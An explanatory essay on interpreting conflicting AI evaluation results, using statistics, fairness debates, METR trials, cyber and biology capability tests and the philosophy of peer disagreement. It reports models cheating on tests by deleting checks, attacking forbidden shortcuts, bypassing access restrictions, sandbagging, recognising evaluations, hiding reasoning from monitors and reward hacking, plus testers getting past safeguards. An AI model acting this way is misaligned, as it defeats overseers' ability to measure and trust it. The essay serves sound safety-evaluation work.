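Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and attributed most of them to different interpretations of the document rather than mistakes. They had built the requests to force a choice between two values, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary requests. Where agreement is low, they suggest defining the document's terms more clearly, adding examples or covering unusual cases explicitly. Until then, the result depends heavily on how we treat the judges' disagreements. In the scenarios where the OpenAI models' responses differed most, the judges' majority verdict flagged all five models' responses 9.7% of the time, but the figure was 49.4% if one judge's objection was enough to flag a response.

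After the clarification, the two annotators of customer-service conversations agreed on policy more often (74% of the time, up from 65%), but their kappa fell slightly, from 0.32 to 0.31. Kappa fell because both annotators now answered "compliant" more often, which raised the agreement expected by chance. Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, rose from 0.32 to 0.60. Whether the clarification helped therefore depends on which measure of agreement we use.

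### Two definitions of fairness

Two sides can also disagree when both define their terms exactly and calculate correctly. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an audit of COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate how likely defendants were to reoffend. The audit followed defendants in Broward County, Florida, for two years. COMPAS had rated 45% of the black defendants who did not reoffend as medium or high risk, compared with 23% of the white defendants who did not. ProPublica concluded that the program was biased against black defendants.

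The vendor, Northpointe, replied that a fair score should mean the same thing whoever receives it. In ProPublica's own data, 63% of the black defendants and 59% of the white defendants with a medium or high rating reoffended. By this definition, COMPAS treated the two groups about equally.

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 why both definitions could not be satisfied. Her argument uses four quantities for each group:

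- *p* is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.
- FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the program fails to flag.
- FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom it flags.

In a group of *n* people, *np* reoffend, and the program correctly flags *np*(1 − FNR) of them. By the definition of PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrongly flagged people for each correctly flagged one. Multiplying these gives the number of people wrongly flagged. Dividing that number by the *n*(1 − *p*) people who don't reoffend gives:

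*FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)*

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR, the last two factors are also the same. Their false-positive rates must then differ whenever their base rates do, unless the program never flags anyone correctly or never flags anyone wrongly.

Suppose a program that predicts reoffending has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.6 and a false-negative rate (FNR) of 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. The base rate of reoffending is 0.5 in the first group and 0.3 in the second. In the first group, the program flags 300 of the 500 people who reoffend and 200 of the 500 who don't, so the false-positive rate is 0.40. In the second, it flags 180 of the 300 who reoffend and 120 of the 700 who don't, so the rate is 0.17. A flagged person is equally likely to reoffend in either group, but a person who would not reoffend is more than twice as likely to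 be flagged in the first group.

The program could equalise the false-positive rates, but the groups would then differ on another measure. If it flagged 40% of non-reoffenders and 60% of reoffenders in both groups, only 39% of the flagged people in the group with the lower base rate would reoffend, compared with 60% in the other. If it instead kept PPV (the share of flagged people who reoffend) at 60% in both groups and lowered the higher false-positive rate to 17%, it would flag only 26% of reoffenders in the group with the higher base rate, compared with 60% in the other.

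A judge who uses a rating has reason to want it to mean the same thing for every defendant. A defendant who would not reoffend has reason to care about the chance of being wrongly flagged, and may object that this chance depends on what other members of their group do. More data about the program cannot decide between these concerns, because the choice depends on values, including how bad it is to detain someone needlessly and how bad to release someone who commits another crime.

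Part of the COMPAS dispute was still factual. Both sides measured reoffending by later arrests and charges, which are not the same as crimes committed. If police arrest one group more readily for the same behaviour, the recorded base rates are wrong, and so are the error rates calculated from them. Better evidence could correct those figures, but the two definitions of fairness would still conflict if the true base rates differed.

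The same arithmetic applies to evaluators of AI models. Evaluator A has a false-positive rate of 10% whatever kind of model it tests. When 20% of the models have the capability, 69% of its positive reports are correct, and when 50% have it, 90% are. A developer could correctly say that nearly a third of A's positive reports in the first case are false, and A could correctly reply that it wrongly flags only one in ten of the models that lack the capability.

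### Benchmarks, a trial and users' impressions

In 2025 METR faced a conflict between benchmarks, a controlled trial and the impressions of the people who took part in it. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, describe the trial. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on large public software projects that they knew well. They listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and random assignment determined whether they could use AI on each task. The AI tools dated from the first half of 2025, mainly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The trial estimated:

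*effect of AI = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1*

Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The programmers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Experts in economics had predicted a 39% reduction, and experts in machine learning 38%.

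The programmers' impressions directly contradict the trial, since both concern how long the tasks took. Even the trial's times came from the programmers, who reported how long they had spent on each task. Those reports implied that AI slowed them down, but their overall impression was that it had sped them up. The reports are better evidence because tasks were randomly assigned to be done with or without AI, which makes the comparison fair. To form an overall impression, the programmers had to guess how long their AI-assisted tasks would have taken without AI.

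Earlier studies that found benefits had mostly measured something else. Becker and colleagues cite experiments in which AI made programmers 21% and 56% faster, but on artificial tasks. Studies of real work found increases of 14% to 51% in output, measured by counts such as lines of code or code changes submitted. AI can raise these counts without getting more work done, for instance by writing longer code that does the same thing.

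Benchmarks were harder to reconcile with the trial. METR had estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete about half of tasks that take people an hour, yet tools built on such models had not saved the programmers time. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent using this model attempted 18 tasks from two of the trial's projects without human help. Its code passed the projects' human-written tests 38% of the time. The tasks had taken people 1.3 hours on average, so this was roughly what the benchmark result predicted.

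METR then reviewed 15 of the agent's solutions by hand and found none that the projects could have accepted without further work. Four had passed all the tests, but none of the four included adequate new tests, and three had poor documentation. The benchmark measured whether code worked, while the trial measured how long it took to produce code that met all the standards of a mature project.

This difference explains why the benchmark exaggerated the tools' usefulness, but it doesn't explain the slowdown. METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to repair one of the 15 solutions, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. The original programmers had needed 78 minutes to do the tasks themselves, so repairing the agent's work would still have saved time on these figures. The programmers may have lost time writing prompts, waiting for answers or checking code, or the repair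 estimates may be too low. METR calls the estimates very rough, and the people who made them had not written the original solutions. Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, evidence against six, and mixed, unclear or no evidence on the other nine.

A larger comparison supports the distinction between passing tests and meeting a project's standards. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four people who maintain public software projects reviewed 296 AI-written solutions to problems from SWE-bench Verified, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human solutions that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided every approval rate by 68%, so a raw rate of 34% became 50%. Even after adjustment, the maintainers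 would have rejected about half of the AI solutions that passed the automatic tests.

Some of the rejections concerned style, but others were for code that broke another part of the project or failed to solve the problem. The tests had therefore missed some of the functional failures they were meant to catch, as well as problems with style. METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work, because each had one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise after feedback. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the size of the gap may be different for current models.

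METR began a follow-up trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part before. The returning programmers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new programmers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. In February, METR (2026) explained that neither estimate was reliable. More programmers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made both problems worse.

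In effect, the follow-up measured how much AI helps with tasks that programmers are still willing to do without it. Suppose a programmer's tasks would all take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for half of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI would then save 25% of the programmer's total time, but if the programmer submits only the tasks where it makes no difference, the trial will find no saving. A larger trial with tasks chosen the same way would give a more precise estimate for the submitted tasks, but it would still leave out the tasks where AI helps.

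The time records had also become less reliable. Some programmers worked on something else while an AI agent was busy and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR thinks AI was probably saving programmers more time in early 2026 than a year earlier, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much, so it is considering other designs. Setting fixed tasks would prevent programmers from choosing what to submit, but they would no longer be doing work they had chosen themselves, as they did in the original trial. Assigning each programmer to work entirely with or entirely without AI would also make them less selective about the tasks they submit, but even more people might refuse to take part.

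## When one test finds a danger and another does not

A's and B's reports cancelled out because each evaluator was as likely to miss the capability as to raise a false alarm. In tests for dangerous capabilities, these two errors are rarely equally likely. A model that can break into a network may fail to do so because of a small budget, a missing tool or a badly worded prompt, but a model seldom breaks in by accident. Suppose instead that each evaluator detects the capability in 50% of the models that have it and reports it in 2% of those that lack it.

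A's positive report now has a likelihood ratio of 0.5/0.02, or 25, while B's negative report has a ratio of 0.5/0.98, or 0.51. By Bayes' rule, A's report raises the odds from 0.25 to 6.25, and B's lowers them to 3.19. The probability rises from 20% to 86%, then falls only to 76%. Counting models gives the same answer. Of 1,000 models, 200 have the capability, and A finds it but B misses it in 50 of these. In about 16 of the 800 models that lack it, A raises a false alarm and B does not. So when A reports the capability and B does not, it is present in 50 of 66 models, or 76%.

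Taking a majority vote would be a serious mistake here. If five independent evaluators with these error rates found nothing and one reported the capability, the probability that the capability is present would be 18%, almost the same as before the tests. Real evaluators often miss a capability for the same reason, such as a budget too small for the task, and in that case even five negative reports would not outweigh the positive one.

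### How false alarms arise

The 76% depends heavily on A's 2% false-positive rate. Suppose A's automatic scorer is lax and reports a break-in for 20% of the models that can't do it. A's positive report then has a ratio of only 2.5, and the probability after B's negative report is 24%. If A's staff read the records of the apparent successes and throw out 90% of the false ones and none of the real ones, the false-positive rate drops to 2% and the probability returns to 76%.

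Repeated attempts also produce false alarms. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of a false success, and A reports the capability whenever any of ten attempts succeeds, its false-positive rate is 1 − 0.98^10, or 18%. The effect on sensitivity depends on why attempts fail. If every attempt on a capable model fails for the same reason, such as a missing tool, sensitivity stays at 50%, and the probability that the model has the capability is 26% given the conflicting results from A and B. If each attempt independently has a 50% chance of detecting the capability, sensitivity rises to 99.9%, and ten failures are strong evidence that the capability is absent.

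When OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on 15 simulated cyberattacks, it counted each one as a pass if the model succeeded in at least one of 16 trials. The model passed 14 of the 15. Under this rule, a single wrongly scored trial can turn a fail into a pass.

Cheating by models makes such errors more common. According to OpenAI, AISI found attempted cheating in 12% of GPT-5.6 Sol's samples on cyber tasks and 15% of GPT-5.5's. The International Network warns that a model may find a solution file left in the test environment, or delete the checks that its code would fail. A model that finds the answer this way has not shown that it can break into the target, though the cheating may still be informative. On one impossible task, Sol ran code on an outside service and set off a security alert at AISI. That run does not count as a success, but it matters to anyone deciding how much freedom to give the model.

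Contamination, where a model has seen the test questions or can look them up, inflates scores without any misbehaviour. Suppose a model can solve 40% of the problems in a subject, but 30 of the 100 questions in a test were in its training data and it remembers the answers. It will get those 30 right and 28 of the other 70, for a score of 58%. An evaluator who set the danger threshold at 50% will raise a false alarm. OpenAI therefore recommends private or newly written tasks, and suggests checking whether a model can reproduce details of a task before starting it.

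### Why a failed test usually gives a lower bound

A genuine success proves that the model can do the task under the test's conditions, but a model that fails might still succeed with better tools, better prompts or a larger budget. Capability scores are therefore usually lower bounds on what a model can do, provided that the evaluator has removed false successes.

Refusals are an easily overlooked cause of low scores. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, reports that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in two of its test sets but scored higher than other models on the questions they answered. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 questions and gets 36 of the other 40 right. Its raw score is 36%, but if it had answered every question, it could have scored anywhere from 36% to 96%. Applying its 90% success rate to all 100 questions would be a guess,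 because the questions it refused may be harder than the ones it answered.

Chance can also hide an ability that a model uses only occasionally. GPT-5.5 completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. A model that really succeeds one time in ten will fail all ten attempts in 35% of such tests (0.9^10), so a second evaluator could easily have run the same test and reported that GPT-5.5 couldn't do it. When a model fails every one of *n* independent attempts, the highest success rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is:

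*upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)*

If every attempt fails, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is 26% after ten attempts and 17% after 16. For large *n*, the limit is close to 3/*n*, so ruling out a success rate above one in a thousand at that confidence level takes about 3,000 failures in a row.

GPT-5.5 successfully attacked AISI's simulated network, but the network lacked the active defences that many real ones have, and the model started with access to it. AISI therefore judged that GPT-5.5 might be able to attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it was inside. The model failed in another simulation, which tested an attack on an industrial control system. Reports that GPT-5.5 "can carry out cyberattacks" and that it "failed to carry out a cyberattack" can both be accurate because they describe different targets.

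### What a safeguard failure refutes

Tests of safeguards have the same asymmetry. One successful attack shows that safeguards can fail, but not how often. AISI's experts took six hours to develop a general method of getting past GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version worked. OpenAI reports that the final version blocked every serious failure that other outside testers had found and verified.

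These reports can all be true. AISI showed that an earlier version had a general weakness. The later blocking shows that OpenAI repaired the weaknesses those other testers had found, but not how many remain. The history of GPT-5.6 suggests that some usually do. In every round of testing before its release, AISI found new general ways to bypass the cyber safeguards, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each one, but reports that AISI still expected further testing to find similar failures. AISI's testers had information about the safeguards that real attackers would lack, so an outsider would probably need longer.

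To support a claim that failures are rare, a tester has to measure a rate and say how many attempts it covers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports such a measurement by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks. Gray Swan placed malicious instructions in material the model would read while working for a user. It estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts on a scenario would succeed against GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the attempts were independent and all the scenarios equally vulnerable, Astra's figure would mean a success rate of about 0.6% per attempt. Someone who faced a single attack could call that rare, but an attacker who made 1,000 attempts at that rate would almost certainly succeed at least once.

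Anyone who reports a rate of zero also needs to state what the test covered. OpenAI gave its models, including Sol and Astra, extremely hard cyber tasks and planted a shortcut in a part of the test system that they had no permission to attack. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. In another test, set in ordinary office work, an access restriction or a warning blocked the way, and Astra looked for a way around it in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol. OpenAI cautions that the zero in the first test does not establish that Astra would respect every limit on its authority.

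### A trial that found no significant effect

A null result is one that shows no statistically significant effect. Readers often take it to mean that there is no effect, which is a much stronger claim. The difference matters when studying whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work that could be misused. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial on this question up to that time.

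The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory during the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 people to a group that could use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to a group that had only the internet. The models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Participants worked alone on five tasks, and the researchers had decided in advance that the main outcome would be completing a core sequence of three. Four people in the AI group completed it (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%).

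Beginners' success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval for this ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI reducing the success rate by about three-quarters and with AI more than doubling it.

The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because only 6.6% of the internet group succeeded, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate to about 12%. Statisticians call this chance the trial's power, and it corresponds to an evaluator's sensitivity. With the usual 5% risk of a false positive, a non-significant result has a likelihood ratio of 0.64/0.95, or 0.67, for a doubling compared with no effect. Someone who thought the two equally likely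 beforehand should now give the doubling a probability of 40%. For a tripling of the odds, where the power was 73%, the same calculation lowers the probability from 50% to 22%.

These figures use only the fact that the result was not significant. The AI group did slightly worse, which is a little more evidence against a large benefit. A trial would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many, to have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling, according to a standard formula.

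Hong and colleagues combined the data from all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive. (The main result's interval describes a different quantity and has the same upper limit by coincidence.) The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. These results make a modest benefit more likely than no benefit, but they carry less weight than a planned analysis would because the researchers chose the method after learning that the main analysis had too few successes to be informative.

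The usual significance threshold of 0.05 can make similar results look contradictory, as one of the core tasks shows. In the AI group, 68.8% of participants completed the task, compared with 55.3% of the others (*p* = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (*p* = 0.025). Only the second result counts as significant, but both point to a similar benefit. The second analysis is not clearly better, since people who kept attending may have differed between the groups in ways that random assignment no longer balanced.

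### Whether the trial contradicts developers' assessments

OpenAI treats GPT-5.5 as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, and its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives the same rating to all three GPT-5.6 models. The main danger this rating covers is uplift to novices, meaning that AI would help people without expertise make and use known biological or chemical threats. A reader who compares this rating with the trial might conclude that either OpenAI or Hong and colleagues must be wrong.

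The two tests assessed different things. The trial began with models from mid-2025, and participants gained access to newer ones, such as GPT-5, only in its last weeks. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, a 2026 launch candidate scored higher than any model SecureBio had previously tested on three of its four knowledge benchmarks. The trial's participants may also have got less out of the models than a determined person could. They had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those in the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which someone trying to cause harm might need help with. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

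OpenAI's rating is also a decision about which safeguards to apply, and it doesn't include an estimate of how much a novice's chance of success would rise. The trial does not contradict that rating, which is of a 2026 model, though it would contradict a claim that mid-2025 models made novices several times more likely to succeed at tasks like these.

It does weaken one possible argument for such a rating, the one based on high benchmark scores. Hong and colleagues chose their models partly for their strong results on biology benchmarks, and leading models were already outperforming experts on some of these. But the benefit to beginners was modest at best. Participants had trouble getting accurate answers on one task, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. One explanation Hong and colleagues suggest is that beginners may lack the knowledge to notice when an answer is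 wrong. A high benchmark score is therefore a poor guide to how much a beginner gains. The same is true of SecureBio's newer scores, which show that the trial's models are out of date but not how a new trial would turn out.

### When the model recognises the test

A test may miss a danger because of weak conditions, bad luck or a small sample, or because the model recognises the test and behaves better than it would elsewhere. The last of these is a particular problem when testing for sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms to hide what it can do.

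Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, by giving it an incentive to score below 50% on a set of questions. The model scored 99.6%, and 100% on two similar sets, but 52% of the samples showed moderate or stronger signs that it knew it was being evaluated. OpenAI reports that some of the reasoning called the exercise a sandbagging test, and that no samples showed signs of this awareness when the incentive was absent. This suggests that the incentive itself made the model recognize the test. That problem is hard to fix, because a sandbagging test has to give the model some reason to underperform.

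A good test result is weaker evidence if the model recognised that it was being tested. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model would underperform when something real was at stake, and that a test would catch 80% of such models and never flag an honest one. A good result lowers the chance to about 5%. But if most underperforming models recognise the test and answer honestly for that reason, the test catches only 20% of them, and a good result lowers the chance only to 17%. Learning that the model recognised the test therefore raises the estimate back towards the original 20%, but not above it.

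Apollo's numbers also limit how much test recognition can undermine its result. The model got at most 0.4% of the questions wrong. Even if every error came from the 48% of samples where its written reasoning showed no clear sign that it recognised the test, its accuracy in those samples would still be about 99%. This argument works only if the written reasoning reveals what the model has recognised, and the International Network warns that a model may recognise a test without saying so.

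A test that finds nothing deserves more trust if it has found the problem before, and Apollo Research's tests have found sandbagging. Its *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes GPT-5 underperforming to avoid losing capabilities. *Scheming research*, Apollo's list of findings by model, records both strategic underperformance and strong evaluation awareness in a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so recognising a test does not guarantee good behaviour. These earlier findings give the GPT-5.5 result some weight, although a method that caught one model may miss another that is better at spotting tests.

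Test results can remain unreliable even when a model shows fewer signs of recognising that it is being tested. Apollo found such signs in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. (The earlier report on GPT-5.5 gave 22.1%, presumably because the tests or the version differed, so the 16% is best compared only with the 43%.) OpenAI acknowledges that Sol may recognise tests less often or may reveal its recognition less often. In one sandbagging test, Sol was completely wrong about the purpose in about 70% of samples. A model that misunderstands what evaluators are looking for is less able to hide it, but it is still responding to a test it has imagined.

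METR extends this doubt to bad behaviour in general. If future models showed much less of it, METR could become more worried, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. A clean result can lower the overall chance of misbehaviour while raising the chance of hidden misbehaviour. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a model is well behaved, a 20% chance that it misbehaves openly and a 10% chance that it misbehaves only when it is sure nobody is testing it. A clean result rules out open misbehaviour, so the chance that the model is well behaved rises to 87.5% and the chance of hidden misbehaviour rises to 12.5%. The total risk falls from 30% to 12.5%, but repeating the test cannot detect what remains. The clean result would be bad news overall only if there were a separate reason to think that training had taught the model to hide its behaviour.

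When a model recognises that it is being tested, the evaluator can be left with little to report. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, and Ivanov, citing Anthropic's system card in a forum post, names strong evaluation awareness as a reason. Apollo later recorded its highest rate of evaluation awareness so far in Meta's Muse Spark. A refusal to assess a model should leave an official's confidence roughly where it was, because it is not a negative report. Apollo Research (2026) notes that the European Union's Code of Practice requires AI developers to use methods that minimise the risk of sandbagging and to allow a safety margin for uncertain assessments.

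Building tests from real work can make them less recognisable. OpenAI simulated Astra's behaviour on more than 54,000 tasks that its employees had given to its coding tool. On matched tasks, Astra received about 53% fewer flags than Sol for more serious misbehaviour. But the judges looked for misbehaviour in the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra is better at controlling that reasoning and less likely to put incriminating information in it. Astra could also underperform without detection when OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring. Some of the drop in flags may therefore come from misbehaviour that the judges missed. Astra also did better in tests that scored its actions, so missed misbehaviour is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

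## When two parties judge the same evidence differently

Evaluators A and B could share every log, agree on the harness and agree on what counts as a break-in, and still disagree about whether the model has the capability. If there is nothing more to test, or no time to test it, each has to decide how much to revise their judgment toward the other's. Philosophers call this the problem of peer disagreement, where an epistemic peer is someone as well informed and as good at judging the question as oneself. An official who has to choose between the two evaluators has a different problem, because she has no interpretation of the logs of her own.

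### Giving a peer equal weight

*Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga, 2007) gives an example in which you and a friend, who are equally good at judging horse races, watch a close finish. You are confident that Horse A won, and she is just as confident that Horse B did. Elga argues that you should now think she is as likely to be right as you are, which he calls the equal weight view.

Elga considers what would follow if you could favour your own judgement. Suppose you were entitled to be 70% confident that you were right whenever the two of you disagreed. After 20 disagreements, you would expect to have been right about 14 races, and you would be about 95% sure that you had been right more often than she had. You would have strong evidence that you were the better judge, without learning who won any of the races. Elga finds this absurd. He compares it to testing your colour vision by looking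 at walls and noting that each one has the colour it appears to have. The problem remains even if you did judge most of the races correctly, because you cannot learn that by comparing your verdicts with hers.

On Elga's view, your confidence that you are right should equal the confidence you would have had, before thinking the question through, that you would be right in a disagreement under these circumstances, so it is not always 50%. If you knew that your friend couldn't think straight in hot weather, you might have expected her to be the mistaken one in 80% of hot-weather disagreements. When one occurs, you should then be 80% confident that you are right. Elga applies the same rule to a case from the philosopher David Christensen, in which you and a friend work out the bill for a modest dinner, and you get $28 while she gets $280. You can favour your own answer, because you would have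 expected an answer that struck you as insane to be wrong. But if she finds your answer just as insane, and each of you has been wrong in about half of such disputes, your confidence should be 50%.

This rule rests on a requirement, also associated with Christensen, that you assess the other person independently of the reasoning in dispute. You can consider her training, her record and how tired she is. You can't conclude that she is bad at reading evidence because she thinks the model is dangerous and you think the evidence shows it is safe, since anyone could dismiss any critic that way. Similarly, A can discount B's opinion because B read only a tenth of the logs, but not because B drew a different conclusion from them.

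Critics of the equal weight view object that it would make people spineless, since thoughtful people disagree about almost every interesting question. Elga replies that we seldom count our opponents on such questions as peers. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion and also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related issues, so even when she sets aside her own reasoning about abortion, she expects Beth to be wrong about it.

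This reply lets Ann keep her convictions, but it weakens Elga's argument. Ann has lowered her opinion of Beth's judgment because they kept disagreeing, which the horse-race example was supposed to rule out. If Ann also set aside her views on the related issues, she might have too little left to judge Beth by. Equal weight is therefore a clear guide for a sum or a race, but a much less clear one for whether AI systems are likely to develop dangerous goals, because there each side's view of the other depends on years of related disputes.

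### Whether the shared evidence still counts

In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly accepts that two equally reliable thermometers reading 68 and 72 degrees deserve equal weight, because the readings are all the evidence there is. He argues that this does not carry over to people who have examined the same body of evidence, because they still have that evidence after they learn that they disagree.

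Suppose that the logs, read correctly, support a 20% probability that the model has the capability. A reads them correctly and says 20%, while B misreads them and says 80%. If they average their estimates, both end up at 50%. On Kelly's Total Evidence View, they should consider the logs as well as the two opinions. The opinions roughly cancel out, but the logs still support a low figure, so the reasonable answer is below 50%. A, who judged the evidence correctly, should move less than B. Kelly had earlier defended a stronger position, on which A might not have to move at all.

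He also argues that splitting the difference makes it too easy to become reasonable. If the logs support 30% but A says 70% and B says 90%, they should settle on 80% under the equal weight rule. It is hard to see how two people who have both misread the evidence could reach a reasonable opinion just by averaging their estimates. A defender of the rule can answer that it covers only how to respond to the disagreement and does not excuse the earlier mistakes.

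The main objection to Kelly's advice is that it is hard to follow. A and B each believe they read the logs correctly, so if both are told the better reader should move less, both will stay near their original figures. Elga's rule is easier to apply, but it can move an accurate judge away from the truth. The two views differ on how confident A and B should be when they disagree, but Kelly's also explains why they should go back to the logs together and find the step where their readings diverge. If the logs still support one answer, a second look may show which.

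Some disagreements may need no resolution. Kelly describes two people with the same evidence, one 70% confident in a hypothesis and the other slightly less confident. Each regards the other's figure as reasonable, and Kelly sees no reason why either should change. A defender of equal weight who insists that they must change needs the Uniqueness Thesis, which holds that a body of evidence supports exactly one level of confidence in any claim. Kelly finds this thesis less plausible the more finely we measure confidence. Two assessors who put a risk at 1% and 2% could both be reasonable, and the difference would matter only if an important threshold lay between their figures.

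### Whether giving way defeats itself

Conciliationism is the view that people should move towards the opinion of a peer who disagrees with them. Many able philosophers reject it, so a conciliationist who counts them as peers seems obliged to lose confidence in it. Knoks examines this problem in *Conciliatory Reasoning, Self-Defeat, and Abstract Argumentation*. In his main example, a philosopher believes in both free will and conciliationism. One peer disagrees with her about free will, and another about conciliationism. If she follows conciliationism, she should give up both beliefs. But once she gives up conciliationism, she seems to have no reason to give way about free will.

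In a later paper, Elga responds by exempting conciliationism from its own advice. He argues that this is not special pleading, because any fundamental rule for forming opinions must presuppose its own correctness. Knoks instead models the philosopher's reasoning as a network of arguments that attack one another, and concludes that conciliationism's recommendations in such cases are reasonable even though they look odd.

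Pollock's rules for defeat show how an odd result can still be consistent. The argument for conciliationism, combined with the second peer's dissent, produces a reason to distrust that same argument. If the argument stands, it is defeated, but if it is defeated, nothing remains to defeat it. Like the three evaluators who accused one another of being unreliable in a circle, it can't be marked defeated or undefeated, so it does not justify belief. The attack on free will depends on this argument, so the belief in free will can't be marked either. The philosopher ends up justified in believing neither conciliationism nor free will. She has stopped believing in free will because of a principle she no longer accepts, much as a driver who isn't sure whether a warning light works has still lost some of her reason to trust the engine.

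The self-defeat objection matters less to an organisation choosing a procedure. An auditing firm can require its staff to reconsider whenever a colleague disagrees. Its reason can be that reconsidering catches mistakes, and it need not claim that the requirement is a basic principle of rationality.

### Which expert an outsider should trust

An official who cannot read the logs herself faces what Goldman calls the novice's problem with two experts. His *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) lists five kinds of evidence she could use: the two experts' arguments, their credentials or other formal assessments of their competence, their interests and biases, their track records, and the views of other experts.

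A novice who can't check two experts' premises may still notice that one answers every objection while the other keeps changing the subject. This is useful but risky evidence, since some people are better at debating. Track records are harder to fake. For example, a novice who can't follow an astronomer's calculation of an eclipse can still see whether it happens on the predicted day.

However, records provide little evidence about rare catastrophes. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a catastrophe from each new model at 0.1% and another puts it at 5%. The first estimate implies a 99% chance that ten models cause no catastrophe, and the second implies a 60% chance, so ten models without a catastrophe would favour the first expert by a ratio of only about 1.7. An official would learn more from predictions that can be tested sooner, such as predictions of how long a task a model can complete.

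The official should also ask what each expert was able to examine. A developer knows how it trained a model but profits from releasing it. An outside reviewer has less to gain from a favourable verdict but may have seen only what the developer chose to share. The two are rarely peers in the philosophers' sense, so giving their judgments equal weight is at most a starting point. The official can also look for concessions. If a developer corrects its report after an outsider's question, she can infer that the question was good without understanding the technical details. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports provide several examples.

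### Agreement on the risk, disagreement on the reasons

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic wrote a trial report on whether its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models might commit sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk was low but disputed parts of the reasoning.

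One dispute concerned reward hacking, in which a model takes unintended shortcuts. Anthropic had trained the model against the shortcuts it caught. It found that as training went on, the model mentioned shortcuts less often in its written reasoning, and that the mentions fell at the same rate as the shortcuts in its code. Anthropic argued that the mentions would have fallen faster if the model had been learning to hide the behaviour. METR accepted the measurement but did not think it was obvious how fast mentions would fall in a model that was hiding something. In terms of Bayes' rule, they disagreed about how probable the observation was under the hypothesis that the model was hiding the behaviour.

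Anthropic and METR also disagreed about whether Opus 4 could conceal bad motives. Anthropic thought this very unlikely, because the model would have to plan the concealment without writing down any of its reasoning. METR replied that the model might not need a plan, because training could have made it a habit to leave such thoughts out. METR said this slightly reduced its confidence in Anthropic's conclusion, but it still considered significant hidden reasoning unlikely, given experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities.

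Anthropic's authors did not accept every criticism and thought more discussion could have resolved some of the disagreements, but they published without waiting for consensus. This was reasonable because both sides agreed about the level of risk and readers could see both documents. If the reviewers had thought the risk was high, publishing the disagreement would not have been enough, because somebody would still have had to decide whether to keep the models in use.

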